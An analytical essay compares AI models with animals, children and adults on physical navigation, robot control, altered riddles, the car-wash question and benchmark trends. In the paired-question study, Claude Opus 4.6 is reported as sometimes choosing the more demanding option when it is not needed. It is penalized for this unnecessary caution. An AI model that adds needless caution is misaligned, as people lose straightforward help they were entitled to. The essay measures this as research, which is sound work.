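The Animal-AI environment is a computer simulation in which the player steers a ball around a walled arena with realistic gravity and friction. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and touching a red zone ends the game. The score falls steadily with time, which gives the player a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal. The test set has 300 tasks in ten levels, with three variants of each task. *The Animal-AI Environment*, a 2025 description of the platform, gives these examples:

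| Animal experiment | Version in the arena |
|---|---|
| Radial arm maze | Starting in the centre, collect a ball from the end of each of eight arms |
| Hidden food | Find a green ball that rolled behind a wall while the lights were out |
| Trap tube | Choose between two blocks to push, one of which would knock the ball into a red zone |
| String pulling | Get a ball out of a red zone with the only block of the right shape, a U |

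The arena leaves out liquids, soft bodies and ropes, which are common in animal experiments. The original paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), describes plans to add them once AI systems could solve the first tasks.

More than 60 teams entered a competition in 2019. They could practise in the arena with all the objects but didn't see the test tasks beforehand. Most entries used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network according to the rewards its actions earn.

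Voudouris and colleagues then turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children aged six to ten. They compared 52 children with 30 of the programs entered in the competition. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs earned 34%, with the best program earning 49%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in an open arena and at choosing the better of two rewards. From the third level on, where obstacles block the way, the children did significantly better.

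Recolouring the walls and floor in one simple task also changed the programs' scores significantly, which suggests that the programs had learned to rely on features that had nothing to do with reaching food. The children coped with such changes.

Every task had at least six children who passed it, but the average child scored below the average pass mark, and the tool tasks were hard for both children and programs. The sample may overstate children's ability, because only 59 of the 107 who started finished all 40 tasks, and those who gave up may have been doing worse. The children also had twice as long for each task as the programs, to allow for their reaction times and for what they could see on a home computer. The youngest children were six, so the study provides no evidence about toddlers.

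### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw a picture from the ball's point of view and replied with commands:

- **Go(10)** moves the ball forward about ten times its own width.
- **Turn(-90)** turns it 90 degrees to the left.
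- **Think** lets the model reason in writing without moving.

The simulation carried out the commands and sent back a new picture. A model could reply up to 30 times in each task. The prompt explained the objects and gave some hints, for example that a transparent wall still blocks the way.

Each model tried every task three times. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels but very few after that. The children did better at every level, and the models never beat the ten best competition entries. At four levels, including counting and tool use, the children's scores varied enough to overlap with the models' very low scores. In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues repeated the first three levels after adding a worked example with pictures. The example made little difference overall, although GPT-4o's score on the obstacle level rose to the lower end of the children's range.

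These results show that the models were bad at steering the ball. They are weaker evidence that the models didn't understand objects, because the controls were so awkward. The models often lined up almost correctly and then rolled past the food. They got a new picture only after a command finished, so a model that turned all the way around could miss a ball it had swung past.

The prompt also told the models never to turn by less than 25 degrees. If a ball was 20 units away and 12 degrees off centre, going straight ahead would miss it by about four times the player's width. To correct its aim, the model had to turn 42 degrees one way and 30 degrees back, which used two of its 30 replies. A child could tap an arrow key while watching the screen. The children also had practice rounds and could learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task afresh.

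A model that can't reliably reach a ball in plain view will also fail to reach one behind a wall, whether or not it knows the ball is there. To distinguish poor navigation from not knowing where the ball is, Mecattaf and colleagues propose training models on simple navigation first. Another way would be to have children play by typing the same commands as the models.

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on these 40 tasks.

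### Rodent mazes drawn as text

The closest newer test is *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), which turns nine standard experiments with rats and mice into small maps made of keyboard characters. The model can go forward, turn left, turn right or stay. It isn't told the goal and has to work out what to do from the rewards it gets. After each batch of moves, it can write itself a note of up to 500 characters.

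Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for a program that moved at random. The best open-weight model reached 68.0%. Bugaud concludes that the open models' shortfall comes from a lack of scale and training rather than a fundamental limit of their design.

But no rodent took this test. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves and describes them as order-of-magnitude reference points. They represent what animals achieve after several training sessions, whereas the models had a single run. That difference favours the animals, but several others favour the models:

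- **Best of three views.** Each model tried every task with three kinds of map, and its score is the best of the three. The leading models had only ten trials per map, so luck alone would raise their scores. A model with an even chance of success on every trial would average about 63% by this method. Using only the view from above lowers the scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 on either side of the rodents.
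- **Visible goals.** In the Morris water maze, a mouse has to remember where a platform lies under the water. On the text map, a symbol marks the platform.
- **Milder rules.** In the radial arm maze, Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, against an estimated 70% for mice. The estimate for mice counts only runs in which they collected all the food without a memory error, and the text version has no explicit penalty for going back to an arm.

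The leading models did badly on one of the simplest tasks, the shuttle box, in which an animal must cross to the other side after a warning signal to avoid a shock. Rats that had exercised regularly avoided the shock about 70% of the time, and inactive rats about 53%. Most of the leading models succeeded 10–40% of the time, while a very simple learning program succeeded every time. Bugaud suggests that the leading models act more cautiously early on, before it is clear what the rewards mean.

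*CheeseBench* is good evidence that language models can now keep track of where they have been on a written map, which the best open model could hardly do in the radial arm maze. It provides little evidence about how models handle walls, weight or falling objects, because the maps contain almost no physics.

### The comparison with a house cat

Yann LeCun has said for years that AI has not matched a house cat. He says cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and the ability to plan. More recently, he told the BBC that no robot understands the physical world even as well as a rat does, as reported in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a July talk in which LeCun explained why he considers language models a dead end.

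In the BBC interview, LeCun stood a pen on its tip and asked what would happen if he let go. A small child knows it will fall, but nobody can say in which direction. According to LeCun, a language model would try to give a single prediction, which would probably be wrong. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a system that builds an abstract summary of a scene and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the direction of the fall.

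The pen is a poor example of what language models can't do. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it isn't limited to one outcome, and it can answer that the pen will fall in an unpredictable direction. LeCun's point applies better to a system that has to predict the whole next frame of a video, because each direction of fall produces a different picture. Describing the fall correctly also doesn't show that a model could catch the pen.

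The difficulty of building household robots is better evidence for LeCun. tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, a Croatian report on the same interview, notes that training robots to iron or load a dishwasher safely has so far been hard and expensive. It also quotes Ingmar Posner, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Oxford and offers LeCun some support. Posner believes that robots will need models that understand cause and effect. This evidence shows that the problem is hard, but not that language models can't help solve it or that LeCun's alternative will do better. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, since AMI Labs has raised more than a billion dollars to pursue the alternative and hopes to start using its model in 2027.

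The Animal-AI arena offers some evidence about planning with a learned model of the world in general. *The Animal-AI Environment* reports results for two learning programs that trained for 25 million steps on one variant of every test task. Dreamer-v3, which learns such a model, would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. PPO, a standard method that doesn't learn one, would have come 61st, one place below a program that acted at random. The learned model evidently helped. But the competition's two best entries, both customised versions of PPO, beat Dreamer-v3 without having seen the test tasks. How the developers trained a program therefore mattered at least as much as whether it had a model of the world. LeCun's system differs from Dreamer-v3, so these results don't show whether his will work.

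No cat has taken any of these tests, and no animal appears to have taken the same test as a language model. Voudouris and colleagues say that comparisons between AI and animals can only be indirect for now, and suggest letting animals play in the arena with a joystick or touchscreen, or building a physical copy of it. Virtual testing is feasible for at least some species, since chimpanzees have searched for hidden fruit in a virtual environment. Until someone tests a cat in one of these ways, LeCun's claim is a plausible judgement based on how cats behave at home and on robots' failures in laboratories.

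### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. If the instruction is "put the plate on the stove", the process is roughly this:

1. The network converts the current image and the instruction into codes, much as a multimodal language model does.
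2. Where a language model would produce the next word, the VLA produces the next small movement. For a typical arm this is seven numbers: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing the gripper.
3. Ordinary control software works out how to move the joints to achieve this.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the plate is on the stove.

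A general language model can also produce the seven numbers itself, though slowly and without practice. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared the two approaches on kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a set of tests for a simulated robot arm. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 and several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

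The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks when they moved the arm themselves, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. It seems to have struggled mainly with judging position. On a subset of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a small cursor over the camera image and ask what object was there and how far away it was.

The models did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and they only had to accept, change or replace it. But every model did worse on the standard tasks than MolmoAct alone, because they changed or replaced good suggestions. The models were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of these.

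The kitchens were simulated, so the figures can't be read as success rates in a real home. Anthropic also had a stake in how its own models did, although Berman and colleagues report many failures. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later.

Some of their other tests resemble the animal experiments. A model steered a simulated four-legged robot by choosing its speed and direction, while separate software moved the legs. In one task, the model had to get around invisible walls to reach a goal in plain view. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on this task, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. Another task was to find a red ball hidden behind obstacles. Mythos Preview had the highest average score across all eleven tasks, 54 out of 100.

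Berman and colleagues also tried a real robot of the same type. They had various models steer it once round an office corridor using only its camera, and none succeeded. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, while others treated the turn into it as complete before they had made it. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin but wrongly classified it as safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, instructed to find a table, steered towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. The trials were informal and had few repetitions, but a young child would rarely make these mistakes.

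### Whether bodily skill should count

Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their ten abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Stephen Hawking's career supports this choice, since he kept doing physics while almost completely paralysed. So does the fact that better motors don't make a robot more intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply the principle consistently. Their list gives credit for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and for speaking in a natural-sounding voice. The principle also doesn't cover most of the failures in this section. In the Animal-AI arena, the body is a ball that can't fall over. In the office corridor, separate software handled the walking. The models still lost track of where they were, and adding a compass reading raised every model's score on the simulated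 walking tasks. Keeping track of one's position is a mental ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues already include a version of it under working memory.

In Berman and colleagues' tests of direct control, the models had to specify forces or joint movements for a legged robot, and none managed to stand a humanoid robot up from the floor. Controlling such a robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Models that answer without reasoning first produce fewer than one every two seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. No person could stay upright by typing out a force for each muscle either. People rely on unconscious processes for this, as Moravec pointed out, and a language model that uses separate software for it is doing something similar.

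Some researchers think understanding and action can't be separated in this way. LeCun believes real intelligence starts with action rather than words, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Mecattaf and colleagues argue that people learn how objects behave by handling them countless times, and draw on that experience to understand words. If handling objects is the only way to learn how they behave, a test that doesn't require a body would miss the source of physical understanding, and a model without a body could never fully pass a good test.

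People may learn this way, but other routes seem possible. Mecattaf and colleagues themselves cite a 2011 study in which inexperienced chicks could reason about hidden objects, so evolution can apparently supply some of this knowledge before any experience. Models without robot training have also become better at judging space. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently got useful information from the images that the descriptions left out. They still failed at the corridor, so nobody knows how far they can get without learning through action.

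A measure of general intelligence should probably include navigation, searching for hidden objects and using tools, with people and models controlling the same robot through the same camera and commands. A model's failure would then be hard to blame on the motors. Dexterity could have a separate score, since it matters little for an accountant's work, but a claim that AI can do everything people do also has to cover the work of cooks, nurses and plumbers.

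## Unpredictable errors on easy questions

A language model may know every fact an easy question requires and answer much harder questions correctly, but still get the easy one wrong. When a robot gets lost in an office corridor, testers can name the skill it lacks and measure it separately. The language model's errors don't come from one missing ability, so they may not show up as a low score anywhere in a profile of ten abilities.

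### Famous puzzles with one fact changed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday, three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question ten times. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who answered six questions each.

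| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both real and altered riddles, the models averaged 67.9% and the adults 65.8%, so a test that mixed the two kinds of riddle would have made the models and adults look about equally good. But the adults often missed the trick in a real riddle, while 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

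Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The highest-scoring model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, which answered without extended reasoning and had to give a one-sentence explanation, while the adults had no time limit. Some of the altered questions are also strange enough that anyone might suspect a trick. One describes a boat full of people, adds that more than one person is on board, and asks how that is possible. Still, the adults saw the same questions and mostly took them at face value.

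Researchers have altered other famous puzzles too. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) includes a version of the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. In this version, his boat has three secure compartments, so he can take everything in one trip. Another altered puzzle is based on the game show with a prize behind one of three doors. Usually, the host opens a losing door before offering a switch, and switching doubles the player's chance of winning. In the altered version, the host asks whether the player would prefer another door without opening one first, so switching no longer helps. A model that repeats the famous answers gets both puzzles wrong.

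The newest scores for trick questions come from SimpleBench, which has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models tested, scored 41.7%. Doroshenko lists 81.9% for a Claude Fable model in June 2026. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, though Tabbit, which makes a web browser, says it could not recheck the original leaderboard. The nine people gave only about 225 answers in total, so the differences between the 2026 models and the human average are too small to mean much.

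### Sums with an irrelevant detail

Researchers at Apple tested language models on school arithmetic problems with irrelevant information added. Mitchell (2026), an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives one of their examples in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. A model that subtracts them gets 185. Mitchell reports that every model in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems. She doesn't give a human score, and some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five as well.

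*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also tests models with distracting numbers. It contains 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as using a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater, and each request includes figures that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. The models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

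Most of these failures don't come from a lack of knowledge. GLM-5.1, for example, mentioned the problem but carried on with the task in 44% of its answers. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact on its own in such cases, the models could often supply it.

The scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tested the questions on a strong model while writing them. They kept the questions it failed and reworded those it passed to make the problem less obvious.

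### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

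Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by the software company Opper, which required each model to choose "walk" or "drive". On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 never did.

Some of the explanations were odd. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" in the initial run, with the explanation that producing the food that fuels a walk would pollute more than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but answered "walk" each time.

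In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll by the same company, Opper, 12 models gave the right answer, to drive, and 22 gave the wrong one, to walk. The two tests used different sets of models, so the higher share of right answers doesn't show that any particular model improved. The question had also become famous by then, and the answer may have been in newer models' training data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated why models get this question wrong. They gave it to seven models with openly available weights, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres, and each of these switched to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

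A model that properly accounted for the need to bring the car would choose driving at every distance. Instead, these models' choices varied with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, though they favoured driving somewhat more. They treated the need for the car as one consideration among others, which a short enough distance could outweigh.

### Testing right answers with a second question

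The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose to drive, but it had only a weak preference for walking to a coffee shop ten metres away, so it may have favoured driving in general. Li and colleagues point out that one can check this by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is the better answer there, and a model that always favours driving will get it wrong.

They built 100 such pairs, in which a small change to the wording reverses the right answer. One pair changes the item to be moved from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp, which is light enough. They tested ten models, and the table shows how often some of them chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

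| | When the situation required it | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but it ranked fourth out of ten when the scoring also penalized unnecessary caution. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than the human raters at telling questions with a hidden requirement from those without one, and only slightly. The raters' scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

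Li and colleagues ran the most careful recent check on the car-wash problem. For models that companies offer online, they used the versions available in July 2026, though some of the models first came out in 2025. The models still did worst on questions where, as with the car wash, something had to be physically present. They chose the right option on 73% of those questions, compared with 92–100% for other hidden requirements. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said to drive only 46% of the time. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

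Better instructions can help, but not reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a prompt told it to reason in a set structure. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the paired questions apart, by about four percentage points.

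Wu and colleagues report much larger gains from prompting, but every question in their benchmark describes a plan that can't work. A prompt that made a model object to every plan would therefore raise its score. To find out whether the gains are real, they would need to add matching questions about plans that work.

### Mitchell's argument about skills and controls

Mitchell argues that we can often predict how well a person will do at a task from how well they do at similar ones, and that this doesn't hold for AI. Someone who can add up Oliver's kiwis can usually still do so when the problem also mentions their size, but we can't safely assume this of a model. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

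Mitchell's claim is compatible with the earlier finding that models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. That finding helps predict which of two models will do better, but not how much either model's score will drop when a problem contains an irrelevant detail.

She also criticises how researchers test AI. Psychologists who study infants and animals spend years learning to design control experiments, but AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods. Mitchell gives the example of a neural network that was highly accurate at identifying malignant skin lesions, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Photographs of malignant lesions in its training data often included one.

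Her other examples concern memorisation. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. People who write exams for humans, such as the bar exam, assume that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

Her criticism is fair for most benchmarks, but some researchers now use such controls. Li and colleagues' second question works like turning the trap tube upside down, which makes the hole harmless, to see whether an animal still avoids it. Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles do much the same. In both studies the control changed the result, because the original questions alone had overstated the models' ability.

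### People get these questions wrong too

A common reply to the car-wash test is that people would fail it too. Opper therefore had the survey company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said to drive. That share was lower than Wunderlich expected and almost the same as the score of GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. Seven of the 53 models did better than the people surveyed, and 46 did worse. The adults in the riddle study also got about one in five altered riddles wrong, even though these had no trick.

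A few silly mistakes can't show that a model lacks general intelligence, because by that standard many people would lack it too. But the survey probably understates people's ability, since respondents had two buttons to choose from and little reason to think about the question. Li and colleagues' trained raters, who were paid by the hour, chose correctly 96% of the time when a hidden requirement applied.

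Few of the people who answered "walk" would actually turn up at a car wash without their car, because getting ready to leave would remind them that they need it. A model that only gives advice gets no such reminder, so the user has to catch the mistake.

We also know roughly when people make mistakes, such as when they are tired, bored or in a hurry, and can plan accordingly. It is much harder to guess which small change to an easy question will mislead a model that has just solved a difficult one.

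### The long tail of rare tasks

Unpredictable errors matter more because much of life consists of unusual situations. A few kinds of task, such as answering a routine email or making breakfast, come up often, but many more come up rarely, such as explaining to a neighbour why a parcel for her dead husband has arrived at your house. Researchers call these rare tasks the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks tasks from most to least common.

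Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The 100 most common kinds then make up 53% of the tasks a person does. The rarest 9,000 make up about 24%, although each accounts for at most about one task in 10,000.

A tester who draws 500 tasks at random from this list will get around 120 from the rarest 9,000 kinds, so the test will miss nearly 8,900 of them. A model that always succeeds at the 1,000 most common kinds, but only half the time at the rest, would score about 88%. The tester could not tell from the score which rare tasks the model fails. People also meet most of these tasks without practice, but they can often manage by applying what they know from other situations.

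The long tail includes both exotic tasks and ordinary tasks with one unusual fact. People often decide whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby, and walking is usually sensible. The trip to the car wash is a rare exception that closely resembles the usual case, just as an altered riddle resembles the famous one. A list of tasks with a single entry for "advice about short trips" would count the car wash question as one the model can answer.

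### Succeeding every time

A model that rarely fails on small tasks can still be unlikely to finish a long job without a mistake. If a job involves 200 separate small tasks and the model has a 99% chance of success on each, its chance of completing them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a mistake, it would need to succeed 99.95% of the time on each task, which means failing about once in 1,900 attempts rather than once in 100.

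The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If they tend to cluster, the model will finish more jobs perfectly but make many mistakes in the others. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A person who was right 99% of the time would face the same odds, but might notice some of the mistakes and fix them before they caused trouble.

Running a model several times and taking the majority answer can help if its errors vary. If GPT-5's true chance of answering the car-wash question correctly is 70%, the majority answer from 11 runs would be right about 92% of the time. But voting doesn't help the 33 models that answered "walk" every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also usually made the same overcautious choice when it failed one of Li and colleagues' paired questions, so the majority answer would tend to repeat the error.

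Models can also handle only much shorter tasks when they have to be reliable. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that took 27 minutes.

METR gets these figures by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Extending the curve to 99% success would give tasks of about seven seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because a few badly designed tasks could completely change the result that far along the curve. Even the difference between the 50% and 80% figures is large enough to affect any count of what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would get credit for a typical two-hour task if the tester required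 it to succeed half the time, but not if the tester required it to succeed 80% of the time.

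## Whether the set of failures shrinks with each release

When a model tells someone to walk to the car wash, a common reaction is that the next version will get it right. Often it does. Some people draw a much larger conclusion from this:

1. Researchers keep publishing tasks that people find easy and models fail, and later models keep solving them.
2. No kind of task has held out for long.
3. So the failure set, meaning the tasks that most people can do and a given model can't, is heading towards empty.

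In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The premises concern published failures, but the conclusion covers all failures, including those nobody has looked for. The argument therefore works only if the published failures are a fair sample of the rest and new models don't introduce many new ones.

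### Predictions with and without a date

Johnson describes the common objection that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. When a model solves a problem that looks new, someone who holds this view can always reply that the problem wasn't new enough. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, object to hypotheses that are narrowed in this way after each new success. In the discussion on Daily Nous, David Duffy suggested that models' weakness in spatial reasoning might disappear, as chat assistants' earlier inability to do arithmetic did.

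This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that models must fail. It doesn't affect the more modest claim that a particular model fails at particular things, which anyone can check. Optimists who answer every failure by saying that a later release will fix it are also making a prediction that no result can refute, unless they say when.

### A bet about pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander did name a date. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company whose staff rate AI output, compared the program to one that treats a request as a bag of words. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts.

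In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander recalls expecting such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them would be about as hard as building AGI, and the two bet $100. They agreed that on 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven carrying a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

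| Date | Image generator | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022, after three months, because he counted three of Imagen's results as correct. Surge AI's raters accepted one. They found no clear bell on the llama's tail and thought the red basketball was more orange than red. He withdrew the claim. The December 2024 score is his own count, but the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed in 2025 that he had won.

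The rules were lenient, since a program with only a 20% chance of getting a picture right would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try.

Vitor overestimated how hard the problem was, but solving it still took longer than the optimists expected. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) and put the chance at 90%, but no model won in 2023.

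Alexander took the result as support for his view that every time people have said AI could never do something without real understanding, it has later done it through better pattern-matching. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on similar ones.

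Marcus then wrote new prompts for the same model, ChatGPT 4o. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

These prompts were new, but they were also harder, with more objects than the prompts in the bet and with bodies and bicycles unlike nearly all those in photographs. The failures therefore don't show that the model had merely learned the five famous prompts. Marcus also reports that the model correctly drew a new prompt of about the original difficulty, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This suggests that the improvement carried over to similar requests but not to more complicated ones, though it is only one example.

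Alexander found the same limit when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compares the model to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects the problem to go away when models can draw one part at a time and check the prompt as they go. He admits he can't prove this, and that the comparison is imperfect because the model still has access to the prompt. No one appears to have published results for newer image generators on his long prompt or on Marcus's.

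### How quickly scores have risen

The bet took three years to settle, but models have caught up much faster on several more recent tests. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports both Tier 4 scores below. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and the text-only version leaves out those with pictures. The early ARC-AGI-3 score is the best that The Decoder reported at launch, before ARC Prize changed the human baseline.

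| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| SimpleBench | 41.7% (2024) | 86.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
| BabyVision, without code | 49.7% (January 2026) | about 82%, claimed by a developer (by November 2026) |
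| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

The results on the two expert tests are evidence of rapid progress, but not of any change in the set of failures, because most people can't do those tests either. The other five tests contain tasks that many people can do without special training, and the results on them strongly support the first premise.

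The ARC series also supports the second premise. ARC Prize notes that scores on the first set took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Models got through the second set in little more than a year.

On the third, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. When the GPT-5.6 Sol score came out in July 2026, Alberto wrote that if the trend continued, scores would be near the maximum by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September, using OpenAI's own memory features.

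Other weaknesses have lasted longer. GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Whether later models have overcome this depends on whether the notes they write count as memory.

The table also leaves out tests that nobody has repeated. No newer scores appear to exist for *KidVis*, the visual test with six- and seven-year-olds, or for language models on the 40 tasks in the Animal-AI arena. A company has more reason to publish a new score when its model has improved, so the tests with up-to-date results are probably the ones on which models have improved most.

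### Why a test made of failures starts low

Some of the rise in scores comes from how researchers choose their questions. They look for questions that models fail, so the first scores are low. ARC Prize describes its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and the researchers who tested models on impossible plans involving lighters underwater kept the questions that a strong model failed.

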